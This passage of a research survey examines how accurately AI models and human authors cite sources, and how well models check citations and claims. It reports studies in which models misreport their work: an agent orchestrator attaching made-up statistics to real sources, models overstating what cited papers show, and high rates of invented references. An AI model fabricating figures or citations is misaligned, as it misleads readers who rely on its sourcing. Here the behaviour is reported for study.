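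*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When a model judge also counted evidence in other passages that Opus 5 had read, the figure rose to 85.1%. The figure for GPT-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models was above 92.5%. So for most of the claims that Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, the missing evidence was in passages it had read but not quoted.

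That does not prove that the models used the evidence, since a passage can happen to contain a fact the model could have stated without it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model with retrieval and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. These findings suggest that developers could fix many errors by improving how models cite sources, without improving how they read them. A researcher who has only the finished answer still gains nothing from evidence it does not cite.

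### Where unsupported claims enter a report

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Searchers collect and summarize pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Any of these steps can lose or alter a fact or its citation.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems. They started with the agent that wrote the sentence and compared its work with the information it had received. If the sentence and its citations matched that information, they moved back to the agent that had written it, and so on until they found the agent that had made the mistake or reached the original web page.

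They sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The agent's input does not fully support the sentence, which the paper calls hallucination.
- The sentence matches the input, but that part of the input had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- The agent kept some of the citations but not all the ones needed.

Only the first type changes the content. The others prevent readers from tracing a possibly correct statement to its source. The table shows results from 20 research tasks.

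| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors where the input did not support the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were lost or incomplete citations. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of web pages, so a reader could not follow them. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and its orchestrator instead repeatedly attached precise but made-up statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength matters more than system design, but they did not run the same system with different models to test this.

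In a separate sample of each AI-Q agent's output, the orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researchers. Many of the researchers' faulty notes may never have reached the final report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it traces them backward and stops at the first mistake. If the orchestrator made a mistake, any earlier one is missed.

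Copying a passage from a single page caused the fewest mistakes, in 3.8% of cases. The team therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator these passages instead of the researchers' notes. In a separate experiment, they told it not to use uncited information. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so this gain in recall could be partly or wholly due to chance. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the copied passages and to 91.0% with the instruction. The overall quality of the reports stayed the same with either change.

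The tracing depends on a model judge, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also examined the whole research process in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. They tested six agents on 100 tasks chosen because they were especially likely to cause errors, and none of the agents was reliable on them. Errors in planning or summarizing carried over into later steps.

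Newer models can also overstate a source they can read correctly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which the search excluded. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol replied that researchers had substantially studied this, but the paper it cited tested different privacy settings with much more data on each user.

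The six models made 43 claims that a cited paper answered or nearly answered the question, and 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. The high error rate applies only to new questions like these, which few papers could come close to answering, so nearly any claim of a close match was likely to be wrong. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader. But the result suggests that a model's summary of a source can be less accurate than its own reading of it.

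### How often do human authors misrepresent their sources?

Researchers have measured the same kind of error in published papers since the 1980s. They call it a *quotation error*, even when the statement isn't a word-for-word quotation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and references. An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The quotations dated from 1984 to 2022, so language models can have caused few of the errors.

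About half of the errors, or 8.0% of quotations, were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one early example, an author wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% of quotations had minor errors. For example, one paper referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

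*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, found errors in 25.4% of references, including major errors in 11.9%. The 2025 figure is lower because it was calculated differently. Papers often cite the same reference several times, and many studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references. For those studies, the 2025 analysis estimated the number of quotations and divided by that instead. With the same correction, the studies from the 2015 analysis give 17.0%, and the combined data show no improvement over time.

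The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, Smith and Cumberledge (2020) checked 250 random citations from high-impact general science journals and found errors in 25% of them.

In the Stack Exchange test, 24.5% of the models' citations received the lowest rating, the closest equivalent to a major error. That is about three times the human rate of major errors in medicine. Claude Haiku's total failure rate of 12.3% is much closer to the human figures. It is below the 16.9% rate for all human errors, but that rate includes minor errors that may not count as failures on the scale used to rate the models.

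These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in other ways. The medical papers had been peer reviewed and edited, while the models' answers were first drafts. Many studies of human citations also counted citing a review instead of the original research as an error, which tests of models generally allow. Results for human citations also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. In a direct comparison, the same experts would check human and model citations on the same subjects without knowing which were which.

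## Do higher expert scores go with better sourcing?

Across models ranging from weak to strong, higher expert scores probably go with better sourcing. But researchers mostly choose among the leading models, and for those an expert score is a poor guide to how well a model cites its sources.

### Benchmark scores tend to rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

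Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, the first component, accounted for about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, and the other weights were also positive and fairly similar, so the sum looks like a measure of general capability. A second, much weaker component separated models good at operating software from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. "Claudiness" in the title refers to this component, which had Claude models at one end and GPT-5 at the other.

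*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

Little of this evidence concerns sourcing. None of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's general component tests citations. Epoch's newer capability index draws on 59 benchmarks, listed in *Included benchmarks*. Two, SimpleQA Verified and TriviaQA, consist of short factual questions, and one, DeepResearchBench, is for deep research, but none is listed as a test of whether citations support claims. Expert knowledge clearly goes with skill in coding and mathematics, but these data can't show whether it also goes with accurate citation.

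The correlations also depend on comparing old models with new ones. Epoch cites a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore analyzed separate periods, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. The later group has only four models, so the drop could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if developers had begun to specialize.

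*The Metanym Game* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Twelve models played a game in which part of the score came from finding errors in other models' work, and their total scores correlated with their GPQA scores at above 0.9. But scores on a part of the game that did not involve finding errors also correlated with GPQA, at 0.95. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence about general capability, not fact-checking in particular.

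### Five leading models compared

The table makes a small direct comparison between support scores from Onweller and colleagues' May 2026 citation study and three benchmark scores for the same models. A support score is the share of citations that backed the claim. The benchmark scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and, for GPT-5.4, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web.

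| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE, no tools | BrowseComp | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 44.4% | 85.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 39.8% | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 40.0% | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 33.2% | 74.7% | 58.7% |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

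where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is first on GPQA Diamond and fourth on support, so its *d* is −3. The squared differences add up to 32, which gives ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. The models with better exam scores tended to have worse citations. HLE also gives −0.6, and BrowseComp gives −0.7. These are not three independent confirmations, because all three use the same five models and the same support scores.

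With only five models, a correlation of this size easily arises by chance. Of the 120 ways to rank five models, 42 (35%) would give a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction. Small errors could also change the result. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 0.1 points on support, and if they swapped places, the correlation with GPQA Diamond would be −0.8.

With only five models, the confidence interval is also wide. The usual method converts ρ to *z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), and then converts the interval's limits back to correlations. For ρ = −0.6 and five models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.60. Eight models were also too few in *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which compared its own calibration test with MMLU, an older knowledge benchmark. It found a correlation of 0.64 with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93, which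 still includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 models, and more if many of them came from the same few companies.

### How noise and a narrow range weaken a correlation

Random error in either measure makes two scores look less related than they are. The standard formula is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the *reliabilities* of the two measures. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models.

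The five GPQA Diamond scores have a variance of 2.7. A score of 92% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, or a variance of 3.7, so sampling error could account for the whole spread. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of sampling error, because the models answered the same questions and an unusually hard set would lower all their scores. But the gaps are small. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are 0.4 points apart, less than one question. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.45% when Vals AI ran the test itself, about two questions more than Google had reported.

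The support scores have a variance of 29. If each score had a standard error of 4 points, which is plausible for about 30 reports per model, noise would account for 16 of the 29 and the reliability would be about 0.44. If the GPQA scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.7 would then appear, on average, as 0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.44), or 0.33.

Noise affects HLE scores less. HLE has 2,500 questions, so its standard error is about 1 point, while the five scores range from 33% to 44%. Noise in the GPQA Diamond scores therefore can't be the only reason for the negative result, though the support scores are still noisy.

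A narrow range of ability has a similar effect to noise. If two scores have a correlation *r* in a broad group of models, and the spread of the first score (its standard deviation) in a narrower group is *u* times as large, the correlation in the narrower group will be about

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Adding four more models from the citation study (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick) shows how much the range of GPQA scores affects the correlation. AI Stats, a site that collects scores reported by developers, lists a GPQA score for each. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.65 points for the original five models and 9.3 for all nine, so the ratio *u* is 0.18. A correlation of 0.8 in the wider group would shrink to about 0.23 in the narrower one.

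For the nine models, the rank correlation between GPQA and support is +0.17. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the main exception, with one of the lowest GPQA scores (73%) and the highest support score (68.9%). Without it, the correlation is +0.50. Changing a few of the models can move the correlation from clearly negative to clearly positive, so neither figure is strong evidence.

The same comparison would be harder with newer models, because the ten best models on Vals AI's leaderboard of September 1, 2026, were within 2.3 points of one another.

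### CiteVQA: right answers with the wrong evidence

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests answers and citations together, which avoids one problem with the comparison above, where the two scores come from different tests. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages. The model receives images of the pages and must answer the question and mark each piece of evidence with a box.

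A model judge grades both the answer and how well the boxed evidence supports it, each from 0 to 5. The *strict score* is the share of questions on which the answer gets at least 4 and the boxed evidence either gets at least 4 or matches at least 60% of the crucial passages. The team identified those passages by hiding each piece of evidence in turn and checking whether a strong model could still answer.

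The table shows the results for nine of the 20 models, with the GPQA Diamond scores their developers reported.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.4% | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 88.9% | 81.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 71.5 | 33.7 |
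| Kimi K2.5 | 87.6% | 74.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.4% | 76.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.4% | 85.9 | 17.5 |

Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same answer score, but Gemini's strict score was more than four times as high. Someone who graded only the answers would have rated them about equally.

The gap between the two columns does not equal the share of bad citations, because the answer score is the average grade multiplied by 20, which includes partial credit, while the strict score is a percentage of questions. But the average grade can be used to estimate how often, at a minimum, a good answer had evidence that failed the strict test. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 4.3 out of 5. If the judge gave only whole-number grades, at least 65% of its answers must have received a 4 or 5. Only 17.5% passed the strict test, so on at least 47% of the questions Qwen3.6-Plus gave a good answer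 but its evidence failed the test. The same calculation gives at least 9% for GPT-5.4. It gives no minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro, since wrong answers alone could account for its strict score.

Slightly misplaced boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures in the paper's breakdown, while evidence from the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35% to 52%. Most of the rest were wrong answers. In one example, though, a Qwen model answered correctly and some of its boxes were blank, which could mean that it found the passage but reported the wrong coordinates.

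The test may also favor Google's models, which took the top two places, because Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to help select the evidence that counts as correct. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the models tested. Its strict score of 22.5 was the best of any model with downloadable weights, but far below the leaders' scores.

AI Stats or Epoch AI lists a GPQA Diamond score for 13 of the models, including small ones. Across these models, GPQA has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the strict score (rough 95% interval 0.38 to 0.93) and 0.62 with the answer score. In this test, expert scores correlated with sourcing at least as strongly as with plain correctness, the opposite of what the five-model comparison suggests.

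Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's strict score on *CiteVQA* was 25 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its support score for web reports in Onweller and colleagues' study was 11 points lower. Pointing to evidence in a supplied document is evidently a different task from citing the right web page after many searches.

### Is sourcing a separate skill?

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have one underlying ability, so improving it helps with everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. If the first explanation holds for sourcing, citations should improve as models become more capable. Otherwise, they will improve only when a developer works on them. Epoch takes its "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the second explanation, because the component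 appears to reflect Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

In the *CiteVQA* results, greater capability seems to help within each company's range of models, but the differences between companies are larger. Google's strict scores rose from 47.0 to 65.4 to 76.0 as its GPQA scores rose from 86.4% to 90.4% to 94.3%. Among the Qwen models, the strict score rose only from 11.1 for Qwen3.5-9B to 17.5 for Qwen3.6-Plus, while GPQA rose from 81.7% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus have the same GPQA score, but their strict scores differ by 48 points.

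Other tests support the general-capability explanation when the models differ widely in strength. *GRACE* (2026) checked whether each step in a model's reasoning was faithful to the documents it was given. Three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters made unfaithful steps 23.8% of the time on average, compared with 43.7% for five models with 7 to 14 billion. But the worst model was GPT-4o mini, a commercial product, at 58.1%.

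In closer comparisons, the more capable model is often less reliable. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, found that GPT-5.2 made more unfounded statements than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Qwen3-VL-8B also did worse than an older Qwen model that it beats on standard benchmarks. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) gave seven models claims with real, invented or no citations. More capable models generally made fewer errors overall, but they were not consistently better at resisting invented citations, and some of the largest commercial models were among the most easily misled.

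Claims can also become more accurate from one model to the next while citations support them less often. OpenAI reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2. Yet in the web reports, GPT-5.4's citations supported its claims less often than GPT-5.2's did. These results don't contradict each other, because the prompts and conditions differed, but they are a reason not to infer accuracy from citation support or the reverse.

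More accurate models may even give more unsupported correct answers. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that look for the cause of a fault in data, and checked whether their correct answers rested on the right evidence. Roughly 15% to 23% did not, and this share showed no clear relation to capability (a rank correlation of −0.25, well within chance). If the share stays at 20%, a model that is right 40% of the time will give unsupported correct answers to 8% of questions, and one that is right 80% of the time will give them to 16%.

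A model can also do well on one measure of sourcing and badly on another. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that, of ten models, GPT-5 mini invented the smallest share of its references, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest, 56.8%. GPT-5 mini also gave far fewer references than most of the other models, so caution may explain part of its lead. When Onweller and colleagues gave models a search tool and measured how well the cited sources supported their claims, Haiku came second of 14 and GPT-5 mini was the worst of the 11 commercial models. *GhostCite* (2026) found that invalid-citation rates across 13 models ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

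The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. A model that can't find or understand the right passage can't cite it reliably, so weak models do badly and general progress helps. Among models that can, the quality of sourcing depends a lot on how the developer trained the model to cite, which search tool it uses and what instructions it gets, none of which GPQA or HLE measures. To separate a model's own skill from the effects of its search tool and instructions, someone would have to test several models from each company, using the same tool and instructions for all of them.

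## Can AI models check facts and citations?

AI models are better at checking a claim against a supplied document than at finding the right document. How well they judge whether a claim is true depends mostly on the evidence they can access. For the earlier sentence saying that a vaccine's efficacy stayed at about 91%, a checker might have to do any of three separate tasks: find the paper that reported the figure, judge whether a particular paper supports the sentence, or judge whether the sentence is true.

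### Finding the source of a claim

*CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) took 130 excerpts from machine-learning papers, removed the one citation in each, and asked models to name the missing paper. For example, an excerpt might mention a database of 10,297 conference papers, and the model must name the paper that introduced it. Models working from memory were right at most 18.5% of the time. GPT-4o reached 35.3% when it could search for papers and read them. Human experts, limited to two minutes per excerpt, reached 69.7%.

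It is possible to score higher than the human score. When a second expert tried the same excerpts, at least one of the two was right in 93% of cases. The excerpts are also unusually hard for models, because the team discarded 124 that GPT-4o could answer from memory.

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) let the model search the text of papers as well as their titles and abstracts, and read the sentences around the excerpt. GPT-4o's score rose to 45.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.1%, about the same as the hurried experts. Exact matching understates these scores because more than one paper can be a good citation. When experts also accepted suitable alternatives, Kimi-K2's score rose from 59.7% to 71.6%. But Kimi-K2 found only 28% of the missing papers in 20 biomedical excerpts, so success in computer science may not carry over to other fields.

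*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task, giving the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini the exact titles of freely available papers and asking for complete reference entries. The table shows how often a request failed.

| Papers per request | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 48% |

Longer lists should fail more often because one wrong or missing entry fails the whole request, but this explains little of the increase. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, a 2% failure rate for three papers would imply about 7% for ten. Wu and colleagues blame the search tools, which fetched far more pages than the request needed. GPT-5 then tended to return an incomplete list, while Gemini filled the gaps with invented details. GPT-5 succeeded when the researchers asked for the same papers one at a time.

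Searching by topic was harder still. Given a subject and a month of publication, the products missed more than 60% of the relevant papers.

Such losses can arise in the search step. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) gave a small model 63 research questions and a collection that contained every paper the original authors had cited. The search step returned fewer than half of those papers, which limited what the model could cite, and the model cited most of the ones it received. That model is small enough to run on a laptop, and the models in *CiteGuard* and *PaperAsk* date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

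### Judging whether a source supports a claim

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven sets of claims and evidence that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. It scores models with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are supported) and recall (the share of supported claims that the model accepts). The best scores, averaged over the "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts, were around 80%, even with a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task.

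GPT-4 accepted too many unsupported claims. In the set written by subject experts, half of the claims were unsupported, and GPT-4 accepted about two-thirds of these unsupported claims when it answered without written reasoning. In a review of more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5, two-thirds came from overlooking details such as a number or an event.

The test that most closely resembles checking a modern research report is *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the PwC group behind the May 2026 citation study. The group produced one long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

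The report contained 624 pairs of claims and citations. Each pair needed one verdict on topic and one on support, which makes 1,248 decisions. Six models voted on every decision, and a human reviewer checked all the results and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The team then tested eight judges against these labels.

Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, so a judge that rejected every citation would agree with the support labels 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance agreement. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

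| Judge | Cost (cheapest = 1) | F1, topic | F1, support | κ, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
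| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.590 |

Price did not reliably predict quality. On support, the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap, so their order in the table could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 lead the two F1 columns, but the labels may favor them because both models voted on those labels. On the disputed support decisions, which the human reviewer settled, Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780.

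The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all the claims that stated the opposite of the truth. They erred more often by rejecting citations that did support their claims. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. GPT-4 was too lenient in 2024, so researchers have to measure each time whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

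The 378 disputed decisions were much harder. Individual voters matched the human label on 38% to 85% of the topic decisions and 43% to 67% of the support decisions. Many disputes concerned pages that covered the right subject but contradicted the claim. The instructions partly caused these disputes, because the topic question also asked whether the page provided supporting information.

### Whole reports and missing text

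Judges do worse when they grade a long report as a whole. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges by planting a single error in a research agent's work and having them score the original and altered versions. On 200 pairs of final reports, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original higher only 47.5% of the time. The figure was 38.0% for GPT-5.4, 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

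These results show that an overall grade often doesn't drop when a report contains one false statement. Equal scores counted as failures, so the judges didn't necessarily prefer the altered reports. The researchers found that judging smaller pieces worked better, which fits the high detection rates when Leung's judges examined one claim at a time.

Some of a model's apparent errors of judgment occur because it wasn't given the relevant text. In *AttributionBench*, about 27% of the errors arose because the human labelers had seen a whole web page, while the model was given only an extract. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a paper was the right citation for an excerpt, it never accepted a wrong paper, but it accepted only 16–17% of the right ones when given their abstracts and 36–38% when given the full text.

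*PaperAsk* made a similar comparison by asking models whether three papers matched their descriptions. When given links to the papers, the web products got at least one verdict wrong in 12% to 18% of requests. The same models failed only 1% to 3% of the time when given the full text. These were easy claims about what a paper covers, so the low rate would not hold for detailed figures. A researcher can still avoid many errors by uploading the paper instead of pasting a link.

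### Judging whether a claim is true

Researchers can test how well models judge claims by comparing their answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, had rated on a six-point scale. The models could also reply that they did not have enough information.

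Answering from memory, the standard models averaged F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, but it lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. Given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the right claim was almost always among those supplied, so the 0.90 mostly measures whether a model can find a verdict and repeat it. Models with web search could also look up the verdict, and the two GPT search models linked to the exact PolitiFact article in about 45% of their answers. A researcher checking a new claim has no such article to find. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and a six-point scale penalizes a model for confusing "false" with "mostly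 false".

Other evidence published after a claim can make checking too easy. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) found that letting models use such evidence raised accuracy by 6.3 points on AVeriTeC, a widely used set of real-world claims. It made almost no difference on a second set, for which searches found little later evidence.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, blocked fact-checking sites, pages published after the claim, and undated pages. They trained a small model with eight billion parameters to search under these rules, using its search and page-reading tools up to 30 times per claim. It averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, the best of the methods they compared. This figure is more realistic for claims that nobody has checked before, though a larger model might do better.

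Even when pages are blocked, a model can still use what it learned in training. *VeriTaS* (2026) therefore adds 1,000 claims from professional fact-checkers every quarter, and generally only the newest quarter is suitable for testing. However, a model can sometimes check a new claim using older facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) gives the example of a claim about Barron Trump and the US Senate, which a model could refute from his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age of 30 for senators. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't test whether the model can handle new evidence.

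*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models without search correctly judged claims about facts that had changed since training only 46% to 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. Supplying evidence helps, but models still make mistakes. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly labeled 83% of 1,390 fake claims when the evidence contradicted them. Many of its errors came from not giving a firm verdict.

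Researchers more often need to check claims that a model has written. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 such claims from models' answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved organizations. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were false.

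All six models that the team tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side remarks. For example, if the question is whether an ambulance is free in Japan, a claim about the ambulance charge is a direct answer, and a claim about hospital fees is a side remark. In both groups, about 54% of the claims with a verdict were supported, 15% were false, and 30% lacked enough evidence, so a different mix of verdicts does not explain the gap. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a checker's average score mostly reflects its accuracy on the less important side remarks.

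### How ambiguous labels change the ranking

Tests of checkers need correct human labels, and many cases have no clear answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks for judging whether a document supports a statement, and found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the document mentioned "United" and the statement the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Whether the document supports the statement depends on how much outside knowledge the checker may use.

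After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth among nine models. Its F1 score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, overtaking it.

The cleaning may have favored general-purpose models. The team looked for problems only in the 344 cases where at least one of four such models disagreed with the human label and three model judges approved that model's reasoning. Two people reviewed each case. Wrong human labels that all four models agreed with would have escaped review. The team left those four models out of the ranking but kept related ones, including o1 and a smaller Llama. The new ranking is probably better than the old one, but the direction of the change partly reflects how the team searched for errors.

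### Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

A judge's errors distort the rate it reports, and anyone who knows how often it errs can correct for them. Let *t* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The measured rate *m* is then

*m* = *at* + *b*(1 − *t*),

and solving for the true rate gives

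*t* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. If it accepts 60% of all claims, the true share of supported claims is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 53%. In a set of 1,000 claims, about 533 would be supported. The judge would accept about 507 of those and about 93 of the 467 unsupported claims, for a total of 600.

This judge overstates any true rate below 80% and understates any above it. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 15.

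Two of Leung's judges, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, illustrate how large the distortion can be. Their F1 scores on support were similar, at 0.671 and 0.649, but their published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted 82% of supported citations and 14% of unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 53% and 2%. On the same 624 citations, of which 18% supported their claims, the measured support rate would therefore be 26% with GPT-5.4-mini and 12% with GPT-OSS-120B. If 60% of the citations supported their claims, the measured rates would be 55% and 33%.

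Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that a GPT-based classifier recognized 92% of PolitiFact's false or mostly false claims but only 52% of its true or mostly true ones. Its overall accuracy was about 89% because 91% of the claims were false. Labeling every claim false would have been slightly more accurate. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the classifier would label 70% of them false.

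The formula works only with error rates measured on similar material. GPT-OSS-120B's rates were measured on a report full of planted errors. If a judge with those rates reported 60% support for an ordinary report, the corrected figure would be an impossible 114%, so its error rates on the ordinary report would evidently be different. The rates can also vary with the model being tested. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudge accuracy by different amounts for different systems, so a single correction may not suit them all.

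Correction also makes the result less precise. Suppose the 60% came from 1,000 independent claims, and the error rates came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims that people had checked. The standard error is approximately

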